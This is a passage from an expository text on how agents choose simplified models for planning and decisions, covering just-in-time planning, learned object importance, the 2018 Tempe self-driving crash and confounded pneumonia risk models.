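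The method can still miss a useful pair. Suppose only two of 20 lights affect the payoff, and neither is useful alone, so all 20 are tied. If the two that matter are last on the list, the method detects their value only when it evaluates the full group of 20, which gains 0.5 but costs 2.

How often this happens depends on the field. Heckerman and colleagues mention a 1968 study of an expert system for congenital heart disease, in which considering one test at a time did not significantly reduce diagnostic accuracy.

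### Stopping when the missing details cannot matter

An agent may be able to show that the details it has left out could not change its choice. Nobandegani and Psaromiligkos propose starting from the variable in question and working backwards through its causes. At each stage, the agent tries every possible value of the earliest variables it has reached. The lowest and highest answers it gets bound the answer the full model would give.

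In the weather example, every recorded day was sunny. To predict tomorrow's pressure from the last few days, the forecaster calculates the probability twice, first assuming that pressure was low on the day before those days, then assuming it was high.

| Sunny days included | Lowest possible chance of high pressure | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.346 | 0.878 |
| 2 | 0.643 | 0.873 |
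| 3 | 0.803 | 0.872 |
| 4 | 0.854 | 0.872 |

A forecaster who only has to say whether high or low pressure is more likely can stop after two days, because the answer is "high" whatever happened earlier. The forecaster therefore knows, without using the full model, that the decision loss is zero. Someone who will act only if the chance is above 0.85 has to include four days.

The limits narrow quickly here because the distant past has little influence on tomorrow. They would stay wide if one early event could still determine the outcome. An event with many causes is also harder to handle because the agent has to try every combination of the causes' values.

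### Building the model while planning

Chen and colleagues propose that people don't choose a construal before they plan, but build it as they go. In their *just-in-time model*, a planner in a maze starts with only its own position, the goal and the cross-shaped wall that appears in every maze. It then repeats four steps:

1. Simulate. The planner imagines taking the next step of its current route to the goal.
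2. Look ahead. It checks the real maze to see whether anything blocks the next square.
3. Encode. If an obstacle is in the way, the planner adds it to the construal and plans a new route from its imagined position.
4. Forget. Obstacles that have not mattered for some time may drop out of memory.

In the maze with obstacles A, B and C, the just-in-time planner first imagines going straight to the goal and runs into A. It adds A to its construal and usually tries the shorter detour to the left, where it runs into B. It then adds B and goes right. The route search is partly random, so the planner sometimes goes right immediately and reaches the goal without representing B. Value-guided construal, by contrast, always includes B, because a plan made without it might fail. The just-in-time planner only has to detect when its imagined route goes through a wall, so it never has to calculate the value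 of a construal.

Chen and colleagues tested the model on data from the original maze experiments. The table shows how closely each theory's predictions correlated with people's behavior in the memory test and in the two experiments with hidden obstacles.

| Experiment | Just-in-time model | Value-guided construal |
|---|---|---|
| 1C (memory) | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 1D (uncovering obstacles) | 0.88 | 0.65 |
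| 1E (uncovering obstacles) | 0.95 | 0.74 |

The memory results barely distinguish the theories, whose predictions correlated with each other at 0.95. The theories differed much more when people had to search for obstacles. The just-in-time model predicts that people look along the route they are imagining. However, the researchers chose the model's settings separately for each measure, which makes a close match easier.

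A stronger test used situations where the theories make opposite predictions. Fifty people saw a ball above an array of obstacles and predicted which of five buckets it would fall into. Some obstacles were certain to be hit but made no difference to the final bucket. Others had only about a 50% chance of being hit but would change the bucket if the ball hit them. Value-guided construal keeps only what affects the answer, so it predicts better memory for the second kind. People remembered the first kind better, as the just-in-time model predicts. The just-in-time model's predictions correlated with people's memory at 0.84, and those of value-guided construal at −0.65. The researchers reused model settings from an earlier experiment instead of fitting them to these results.

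In another experiment, the obstacles included teleporters, which move the ball from an entrance to an exit. Swapping the entrance and exit changed the ball's path but left the scene looking almost the same. People remembered an obstacle much better when the ball hit it than when it didn't, so it's unlikely that they were just remembering whatever stood out visually.

These results count against the claim that people represent only what is worth representing. People seem to remember what their simulation used, including details that turn out not to matter. That may still be a good use of limited resources, because finding out in advance which details matter would take extra work.

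### When just-in-time planning pays off

Chen and colleagues compared the efficiency of four kinds of planner on 40 randomly generated mazes. Each maze was a 10 × 10 grid with 5 to 10 obstacles. One planner used the just-in-time model, one included every obstacle, one included a random selection, and one used value-guided construal. The score was

−(length of the route) − α × (positions searched) − β × (obstacles represented)

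where α and β are the penalties for computation and representation. The just-in-time planner had the highest score for most combinations of α and β. Value-guided construal won when computation was free and the penalty for representing obstacles was low. Including every obstacle won when computation was expensive and representation was cheap, probably because it avoids planning a new route after each collision.

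The just-in-time planner also represented fewer obstacles on average than value-guided construal. In one maze, the best construal contained every obstacle, while the just-in-time planner needed only about half of them. Much of this difference comes from how the two theories handle mistakes. Under value-guided construal, a planner that leaves out an important obstacle may keep walking into it forever, so almost any obstacle that could cause this is worth including. The just-in-time planner can leave out more because it corrects its route as soon as it notices a problem.

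This works only under two conditions. First, effects must be local, so that anything that could interfere with a step is near the imagined route. If a switch on the far side of the maze locks the exit, looking at the next square won't reveal it. Second, the planner must be able to look at the scene again whenever it needs to. A driver planning a trip at home can't look at the bridge to check for ice.

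Looking ahead is also better at finding obstacles than opportunities. A planner that runs into a locked door will add the door to its model, but it may miss the key in another room if nothing on its route leads there. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were simpler than most real situations. The scenes didn't move, only a few objects mattered, and the instructions made clear which object to follow. They suggest that in familiar places people may combine looking ahead with knowledge of what has mattered before.

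### Learning which objects to include

An agent that has solved similar tasks can learn to estimate how useful each object will be. In *Planning with Learned Object Importance in Large Problem Instances*, Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to do this for tasks with hundreds or thousands of objects. The network scores each object between 0 and 1. The agent plans with only the objects that score above a threshold, then checks whether the plan works in the full task. If it fails, the agent lowers the threshold and tries again with more objects.

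In one example, a robot has to put block B on block D, but block A is on top of B. The robot first plans with only B and D, and the plan fails because it ignores A. After the robot lowers the threshold to include A, the new plan works. The robot never has to consider block C, which is irrelevant.

This avoids the paradox because checking a plan is usually much easier than finding one. If the planner can solve the full task given enough time, the method will also find a solution eventually, because in the worst case the agent includes every object.

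Silver and colleagues got their training data from fewer than 50 small tasks. For each one, they started with all the objects and removed them one at a time, as long as the planner could still solve the task. Unlike adding details one at a time, this would keep both lights in the matching example, because removing either one ruins the result. But it requires solving the full task first, which is practical only when the task is small.

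Removing objects from the model one at a time can also fail to find a good small model. Suppose there are ten objects and the goal is to have a number of them that is divisible by ten. Removing any one object from the model makes the goal harder to reach, so the search stops with all ten. But a planner that considered none of the objects would correctly do nothing.

The network scores each object separately, so it gives identical objects the same score. If a recipe needs three eggs and there are a dozen, the agent must include all twelve or none. The network also learns from tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions as the ones it will face. Chen and colleagues note that estimates learned from experience do not easily generalize to new kinds of task.

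Language models may help with this, because their training data contains a lot of information about what things are for. *Semantic Partial Grounding via LLMs* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to remove irrelevant objects and actions from 175 planning tasks. A standard planner then had up to 30 minutes to solve each one. It solved 161 of the full tasks, but the reduced versions led to valid plans for only 139 of the 175. The planner gained 10 tasks that it couldn't solve before the removals and lost 32 that it could.

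The averages below are for tasks that the planner solved both ways.

| Type of task | Planning time, full | Planning time, reduced | Plan cost, full | Plan cost, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving crates (Depots) | 192 s | 158 s | 74 | 67 |
| Flying passengers (Zenotravel) | 1,154 s | 371 s | 457 | 493 |
| Buying goods (TPP) | 696 s | 28 s | 624 | 850 |

In one of the flying tasks, GPT-5 removed three people who didn't need to go anywhere and reduced the number of aircraft from 24 to 11. Removing the people doesn't make the plan worse. Using fewer aircraft can make the plan longer, but the planner finds it much sooner. In the crate tasks, the plans improved because the planner had time to look for better ones.

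These results also show the limits of checking only whether a plan works. Canonaco and colleagues tested the neural network method too. Its plans for the flying tasks were all valid, but their cost averaged 7,390 and varied enormously from task to task.

An agent that tried each reduced task first, and the full task if that failed, could have solved 171 of the 175, but it would have taken longer whenever the first attempt failed. Other methods try to recover from mistakes without returning to the full task. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Long-Horizon Task Planning Under Complex Logical Constraints* (2026) warns that removing even one critical object can make a task unsolvable. *Fast Task Planning with Neuro-Symbolic Relaxation* (2025) describes a system that relaxes some of the original task's rules and solves this easier version. The objects in this rough solution are likely to be important,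 so the system restores any it had removed.

### Keeping the details that open up new goals

An agent that faces many tasks also has to decide which details to keep for later. In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) propose a criterion called *representational empowerment*, which is high when an agent can reliably produce many different future models by editing its current one. In practice, the researchers count two models as different only if they allow the agent to achieve different goals.

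In open-ended tasks, the agent cannot calculate this exactly, so it estimates the value of adding a detail d to its model M as

q × Σ [p(g | M + d) − p(g | M)] − cost

The sum is over sample goals g that the agent can't yet achieve but that d might make possible, p is the success rate, and q is the estimated chance that the detail is valid. The score is again benefit minus representation cost, but the benefit is summed over many possible goals. The researchers set the cost at 0.5 per detail. If a valid detail raises the success rate from 0 to 0.8 on three goals, its score is 3 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.9, so the agent keeps it. If it raises the rate from 0 to only 0.4 on one goal, its score is −0.1, so the agent discards it.

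In one study, 70 people learned how the temperature, color and weight of flasks affected one another. At each step they could view the results on a scale with two, four or eight levels. Finer scales showed more differences but were noisier. People chose the four-level scale 43% of the time, and those who used it more tended to achieve more goals, although the correlation was only 0.24.

In the main analysis, representational empowerment predicted people's choice of scale better than the alternatives, including a preference for gaining as much information as possible. But the researchers had to reconstruct what each participant believed at each step. Across the 12 methods they tried, the median improvement in prediction was close to zero, so the study is weak evidence that people use this criterion.

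The simulations give more direct evidence that representational empowerment can help an agent. Dai and colleagues measured how accurately agents learned the causes in new tasks, with scores from 0 to 1. When the four-level scale was the most reliable, agents that chose their scale by representational empowerment scored 0.70, compared with 0.43 for those that used information gain and 0.38 for those that chose at random. However, when the two-level scale was best for learning the causes, agents using empowerment still chose the eight-level scale 91% of the time, and their score fell to 0.14, while agents that always used two levels scored 0.52.

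The researchers also used the criterion in a planner based on the language model DeepSeek-R1. As the planner explored simple grid worlds, the language model proposed new concepts and actions, such as whether a door is unlocked or how to fetch a key. The planner tested each proposal on sample goals and kept those with a high enough score. In new environments, it succeeded about 47% of the time in one set of grid worlds and 48% in another. A version that kept every proposal that worked reliably in its own tests did much worse, succeeding only 3% and 6% of the time. The researchers ran each set only three times and describe the results as preliminary.

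The planner scores proposals mostly one at a time, so it can undervalue details that help only in combination. Dai and colleagues reduce this problem by testing groups of proposals together before accepting them, but acknowledge it remains a limitation.

In one new environment, the planner succeeded less than 15% of the time, as did every other method tested. The task was to put one object next to another, and a third next to a fourth. During training, the language model had suggested only goals about single objects or the agent itself, such as holding a key. Even when it proposed the concept "next to", none of the sample goals needed it, so the planner discarded it.

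## Leaving out rare situations: the 2018 Tempe crash

An agent that judges each detail by how useful it has been so far will tend to drop details that matter only in rare situations. This is often harmless, but some rare situations are so dangerous that ignoring them is a serious mistake. In March 2018 an experimental self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its simplified model of how people and vehicles move left out what she was doing.

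### Why rare dangers drop out of a model

The value of including a rare situation in a model is roughly its probability times the loss from ignoring it when it occurs. In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu similarly measure an outcome's importance by multiplying its probability by its utility, which is the amount an agent omits from the expected utility by leaving the outcome out.

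Suppose something happens on 1 trip in 1,000, and a driver who has ignored it then loses 10,000. Ignoring it loses 10 per trip on average, so the driver should include it if the representation cost is less than that. A driver who estimates the loss from the last 500 trips will get one of these results:

| Times it happened in 500 trips | Chance of this | Estimated loss per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0 |
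| 1 | 30% | 20 |
| 2 or more | 9% | 40 or more |

The estimates are right on average, but no single one is close to 10. Most drivers will have no sign that the danger exists.

Estimates of a rare event's probability improve slowly with experience. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) gives the typical error in estimating a small probability p from m trials as about 1/√(mp), as a fraction of p, and concludes that m has to be much larger than 1/p. To estimate a 1-in-1,000 chance to within about 10%, the driver needs 100,000 trips. The size of the loss is just as hard to estimate, because the only evidence comes from the few times the event happened, and the driver can learn little from one minor scare about how bad the next case will be.

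People can still miss a rare disaster when they imagine the future instead of remembering the past. Lieder and colleagues consider a choice, such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet, with a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion units of utility. The expected loss from that disaster is 1,000 units, while no other outcome changes utility by more than 1 unit. A rider who imagines outcomes as often as they really occur would have to imagine almost 700,000 of them to have an even chance of thinking of the disaster.

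*Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events* (Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer, 2017) points out that computer planners that work by sampling have the same weakness. *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates it with a choice between two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the safe door earns a reward of 10. The tiger is behind the right door only 1% of the time, but opening that door when the tiger is there loses 10,000. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 and lets it hear the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time.

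If the agent hears the tiger on the left, the chance that it is on the right falls to 0.18%. Opening the right door still loses 7.8 on average, so the agent should listen again. But if the planner samples 500 scenarios, there is a 41% chance that none of them has the tiger on the right, in which case opening the right door looks like a certain gain. In the experiments, an ordinary planner with 500 scenarios had an average total reward of −2.2, compared with about 3.7 for a planner that deliberately oversampled the rare case.

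Designers can also dismiss a rare situation without estimating anything. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), staff described the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

### From detection to impact

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo SUV was approaching at about 45 mph. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

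The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar first detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away.

| Seconds before impact | What the system classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | no prediction |
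| 5.2 | unknown object | nowhere |
| 4.2 | vehicle | nowhere |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and unknown object | along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | bicycle | nowhere |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's path |

The system planned to steer around Herzberg 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency for the first time. It then withheld emergency braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

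### What the system left out

The system predicted an object's path partly from its type. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It did not predict how unknown objects would move, so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

Uber's self-driving system expected pedestrians to cross the road only near a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The NTSB's final report contradicts this, stating that the system could identify pedestrians elsewhere but didn't assign them the goal of crossing. It could still use the speed and direction of someone's movement to predict that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian,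 but it never classified Herzberg as one.

The system also used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but it discarded them whenever the object's classification changed. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the new prediction then depended only on the new classification. So the system repeatedly predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was, even though it had been detecting her at successive points as she crossed the road.

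The last simplification was a one-second delay before the system acted when avoiding a collision required very hard or sudden braking. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The delay gave the system time to check the danger and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. Afterwards, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce the force of the impact.

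### How the simplifications combined

Each of these choices looks fairly harmless if the rest of the system works. A pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk is still predictable from their movement. Discarding an object's earlier positions does little harm if its classification rarely changes. A one-second pause matters less if the car usually detects dangers early and the operator is watching.

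In Herzberg's case, the simplifications removed safeguards against one another's errors. The system kept changing its classification of her, and each time it discarded the evidence that she was moving across the road. It then relied on what vehicles, bicycles or unknown objects usually do, and it did not predict that any of them would cross. When it finally detected the danger, so little time was left that the one-second pause used up most of it.

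If the system had predicted the collision 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 243 feet away, the car could have stopped with a steady deceleration of about 2.7 m/s². This is far below the 7 m/s² that the system counted as an emergency, so the pause would not have applied. At 1.2 seconds, removing the pause alone would have achieved little, because Uber had also limited how quickly braking could increase, and reaching full strength took 1.4 seconds. By a rough calculation, braking within these limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to the low or middle thirties.

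Testing each simplification separately could therefore have made the whole system look safer than it was, much as checking one variable at a time misses details that are useful only together.

Uber had also turned off the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and didn't depend on Uber's software. The Volvo system's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and its braking system avoided her in 17 of them. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

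### The operator and the company

The driving system was only part of the cause. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards it. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

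She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, linked her inattention to these uneventful trips. People become worse at watching for failures as automation becomes more reliable, an effect investigators call *automation complacency*. If a dangerous failure occurs on 1 trip in 1,000, an operator has a 93% chance of completing 73 trips without seeing one.

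Uber had done little to counter this. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The group had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was that the operator, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and failure to address automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. According to *What's my role?* (2024), prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled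 with Herzberg's family out of court.

### The crash as a failure of coarse modeling

The board found that the system failed to predict Herzberg's path because it misclassified her, discarded her earlier positions and had no crossing goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risks of these limitations. Describing the limitations as a coarse model is an interpretation. The reports contain no finding that limited computing power forced Uber to simplify. According to the reports, Uber added the pause in braking because of false alarms and turned off Volvo's system because of technical conflicts.

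*Fast or Accurate?* (2022) interprets the crash differently, as a failure to balance accuracy against speed, in which the car's sensors disagreed about whether a pedestrian was there and the car did not resolve the disagreement in time. But in the board's timeline, every classification after the first came from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The main difficulty seems to have been that the classification kept changing and the system started again each time.

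In decision-model terms, the system deleted the possibility that an unknown object or a bicycle might cross the road. Averaging it out would have meant giving every such object a small chance of crossing. If hitting someone is a million times as bad as slowing down unnecessarily, and slowing down always prevents the collision, the car should slow down for any object with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of entering its path. A car that treats the chance as zero won't slow down however bad the collision would be. The more cautious car would also slow down for many harmless objects, so Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable.

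Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained operators to deal with them. The rare event was the combination of a crossing pedestrian, a classification that kept changing and an operator who wasn't watching. The crash therefore suggests that designers can know about a situation and still underestimate how badly their system will handle it. It is weak evidence that they overlook situations they have never seen.

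### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The new software could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road at any point. It kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it no longer paused before emergency braking. It would also brake hard to make an unavoidable collision less severe. Uber changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, returned to two operators per car, and installed cameras that sounded an alert if the person driving looked away for several seconds.

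Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a version of its software from September 2018. In this simulation, the system correctly classified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before impact, which would have prevented the crash. As the NTSB notes, this version included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much each one contributed. Uber also ran the test itself, on a case it already knew about. It reported no increase in false alarms, but only for speeds up to 25 mph, and the car in Tempe had been traveling at almost twice that.

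### Searching for rare dangers directly

Uber's record before the crash contained little warning. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Its test fleet had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents. The Uber car hit something in only two of them, and neither involved a pedestrian. This record also reflects the operators' interventions, so it is even less informative about how safe the software was by itself.

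Ordinary driving is a very slow way to measure rare dangers. Kalra and Paddock estimate in *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating a self-driving car's reliability in avoiding deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites their figure that testers would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A car with exactly that death rate would be expected to cause about three deaths over this distance, and would have only a 5% chance of causing none. The Tempe route was 11.2 miles long, so 50,000 trips come to about 560,000 miles, or about one five-hundredth of the 275 million needed.

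Testers can learn more by making dangerous situations common in their tests. In *importance sampling*, a tester or planner draws rare but dangerous cases more often than they really occur, then gives each one less weight to compensate. In the tiger example, the improved planner drew the rare case 60% of the time instead of 1%, and gave it one-sixtieth of the weight. Luo and colleagues found that this planner did almost as well as possible with only 32 scenarios. The method also helped a simulated robot avoid landmines, but made little difference in a task with no rare dangers.

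Lieder and colleagues suggest that people may do something similar. They derive a rule under which an agent thinks of an outcome more often the more likely it is and the further its utility is from the average. The one-in-a-million disaster would then have about a 50% chance of being the first outcome the agent thinks of. They argue that this could explain why people overestimate how often extreme events happen, and why doing so can be sensible when time is limited.

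*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to testing. Its algorithms learn which sequences of events are likely to end in failure, and use those sequences to estimate how often a system will fail. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) draws on the Tempe crash and later ones to recommend testing cars on rare events and on how they recover, as well as on normal driving.

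These methods need some idea of which situations to emphasize. Luo and colleagues ran 50,000 simulations for each task to learn this, and they chose by hand the features that described the situations, such as the distance to the nearest mine. If a simulator contains no pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, no sampling method will find one.

Uber already knew that pedestrians might jaywalk. Its operators trained on a closed course with motorized dummies that simulated pedestrians, including jaywalkers. Uber could have looked for the failure directly by testing the driving system with the same dummies, at night and with bicycles. After the crash, Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom ran a similar test on a standard Volvo of the same model, using a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car's own emergency braking either avoided the dummy or slowed the car significantly before impact.

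## Leaving out the cause behind the data: pneumonia risk prediction

A driver who averages out ice can trust the average, because crossing the bridge doesn't change how often ice forms. But when a variable's average depends on what the decision-maker does, a model that leaves the variable out can predict accurately and still recommend harmful choices. In the 1990s, researchers building models to help doctors treat pneumonia found this problem before using the models on patients.

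### Deciding whom to admit

Doctors can treat pneumonia at home with antibiotic pills or in the hospital with intravenous drugs. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, put the cost of a US hospital case in 1994 at $7,517, compared with at most $421 for treatment at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, add that hospitals are dangerous and low-risk patients are safer at home. The researchers therefore wanted to predict each patient's risk of death, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and send low-risk ones home.

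*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods, including a neural network, a set of learned if-then rules, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted risk factors. The researchers built the models with data on 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352, of whom about 10% died. Among the 30% of patients each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died. The eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

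Overall accuracy was a poor guide to which model would help doctors. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) first weighted all errors equally. The resulting rules were right about 90% of patients, but they classified nearly everyone as low risk, and 10% of those patients died. The researchers then treated wrongly calling a patient low risk as 30 times as bad as the opposite mistake. The new rules were right about only 45% of patients, but only 1% of those they classified as low risk died.

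### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

According to one learned rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Caruana and colleagues explain that this was a true pattern in the data. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate to below the average.

The models used 46 facts about each patient, such as age, medical history, blood tests and chest X-rays. None of these recorded whether the patient went to intensive care, so no one could tell from the data why asthma patients did well. The data also came only from hospital patients. Cooper and colleagues stated in 1997 that they had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of death in the hospital would also have a very low risk at home, but asthma patients sent home on this assumption could die.

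The neural network was the most accurate model, but the researchers assumed that it had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They could correct this by, for example, retraining it without the asthma patients, but they could not read the network to see what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received unusually intensive treatment, the network might have led doctors to send them home too. The team therefore rejected the network before it could harm any patients, and went forward only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could correct it by changing a single number.

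Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On one set of data, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. These figures match the 2005 results of Cooper and colleagues, whose models predicted severe complications and some emergency admissions to intensive care as well as deaths.

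The team gave up less accuracy for a readable model than this gap suggests. In the same 2005 test, the learned rules scored 0.85, and logistic regression had scored 0.83 when the researchers trained it on fewer patients. On the larger hospital dataset, the network beat logistic regression by only about 0.02.

### When the average depends on the policy

As an invented example, suppose pneumonia patients with asthma die 5% of the time with intensive care and 25% of the time without it, while other pneumonia patients die 10% of the time with or without it. If every asthma patient in the data received intensive care, a model that doesn't account for that care will estimate their risk at 5% and rank them as the safer group. If a hospital sends them home because of this ranking, their death rate will rise from 5% to 25%.

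The 5% figure comes from averaging over the care that patients received:

P(death | asthma) = q × 5% + (1 − q) × 25%

Here q is the share of asthma patients who get intensive care. In the old data q is 1, but the hospital's new policy makes it 0. The model evaluates the new policy using an average calculated under the old one. Averaging out a variable preserves the ranking of acts only if the weights reflect how each act changes the variable's probabilities.

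| Share of asthma patients in intensive care | Their death rate | Compared with other patients (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | seem safer |
| 75% | 10% | seem equally safe |
| 50% | 15% | seem less safe |
| 0% | 25% | seem much less safe |

An administrator forecasting next year's deaths can safely use the 5% figure if there is no plan to change who gets intensive care. A doctor deciding where to treat a patient needs to know how much intensive care would help. In this example, it lowers the risk by 20 percentage points for asthma patients and has no effect on the risk for the others.

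The average is safe to use for a decision if the omitted variable doesn't respond to the new policy or doesn't affect the outcome. Penalizing dangerous mistakes more heavily, as Ambrosino and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem, because in data from hospital patients, classifying an asthma patient as low risk nearly always looks correct.

Other findings can depend on doctors' behavior in the same way. In Caruana and colleagues' model, patients with no recorded blood urea nitrogen test had a lower risk. They suggest that doctors don't usually order the test for patients who look healthy. If so, the missing result is useful only while doctors keep making that judgment. If the hospital started testing everyone, it would lose this information.

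Retraining on new data would not reliably solve the problem either. After a year of sending asthma patients home, the hospital would find that 25% of them had died, and would start admitting them again. Their death rate would then fall back to 5%, and the next model would again rank them as safest.

### Acting on a wrong causal model

*Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (Spiegler, 2016) presents a general economic theory of this kind of feedback. A decision-maker has a causal graph, with arrows running from causes to effects, and estimates the strength of each link from long-run data. The estimates fit the data as well as the graph allows, but the graph may be wrong.

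Ambuehl and colleagues explain in their review why a wrong graph can be harmless for prediction. Someone who thinks that fever causes flu can predict flu from a thermometer as well as someone who knows that flu causes fever, because both graphs allow the same statistical relationships between the two variables. But the person with the wrong graph will wrongly expect to cure the flu by bringing down the fever. To predict the effects of every possible intervention, the decision-maker needs exactly the right graph.

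Some wrong graphs also distort predictions. Suppose salt intake is uncorrelated with lifespan, but a blood marker has a correlation of 0.71 with each. A researcher who assumes that salt affects lifespan only through the marker will multiply the two correlations and infer a correlation of 0.5 between salt and lifespan. Ambuehl and colleagues report that this is the largest error possible with a single marker when the variables follow a normal distribution. With a long enough chain of markers, the false correlation can get arbitrarily close to 1.

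Spiegler's best-known example, the Dieter's Dilemma, shows how a wrong graph can affect the data a person learns from. A dietary supplement hides a harmless symptom of a disease but doesn't affect the disease itself. The person believes the symptom causes the disease, so they think the supplement might prevent it.

The example works as follows with invented numbers. The person is ill on half of all days, whether or not they take the supplement. Without it, the symptom appears on every day of illness and on no other day. With it, the symptom never appears. If the person takes the supplement half the time, a typical four days look like this:

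| Supplement | Ill | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | no |
| no | yes | yes |
| no | no | no |

The person is ill on one of the three days without the symptom and on the only day with it. They conclude that the supplement reduces the chance of illness to 1/3 by preventing the symptom. Without the supplement, they expect the symptom half the time, so they put the chance of illness at ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/3 = 2/3. The supplement therefore seems to reduce the risk from 67% to 33%, although the true risk is 50% with or without it.

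The apparent benefit depends on how often the person takes it:

| How often they take it | Apparent risk without it | Apparent risk with it | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| Half the time | 67% | 33% | 33 points |
| Almost always | 75% | 50% | 25 points |

Suppose a day of illness costs the person 30 and the supplement costs 10. The supplement then seems worth taking if it reduces the risk of illness by more than 33 percentage points. Someone who rarely takes it will want to take it more often, and someone who nearly always takes it will want to cut back. They end up taking it half the time, which wastes 5 per day on average. Spiegler calls this a *personal equilibrium*, in which people's actions produce data that seem to justify those actions when interpreted with their own model.

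The hospital has a similar equilibrium when it gives intensive care to 75% of asthma patients. They then die as often as everyone else, so the model gives no reason to treat them differently. Ten of every 100 asthma patients die, twice as many as under the original policy.

Spiegler also gives a condition that rules out this feedback. If the agent doesn't see a variable as a direct result of the act, then knowing the act must not help predict that variable once the agent knows the causes it recognizes for the variable. The dieter recognizes only the symptom as a cause of illness, but on symptom-free days the chance of illness is 50% with the supplement and zero without it, so the condition fails. It also fails in the hospital, because two asthma patients can have very different risks depending on their care.

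The theory assumes that people never question their causal model. The dieter could discover the mistake by comparing days with and without the supplement, since illness is equally common on both. The hospital could not make a similar comparison with its old data, because all of its asthma patients had received intensive care.

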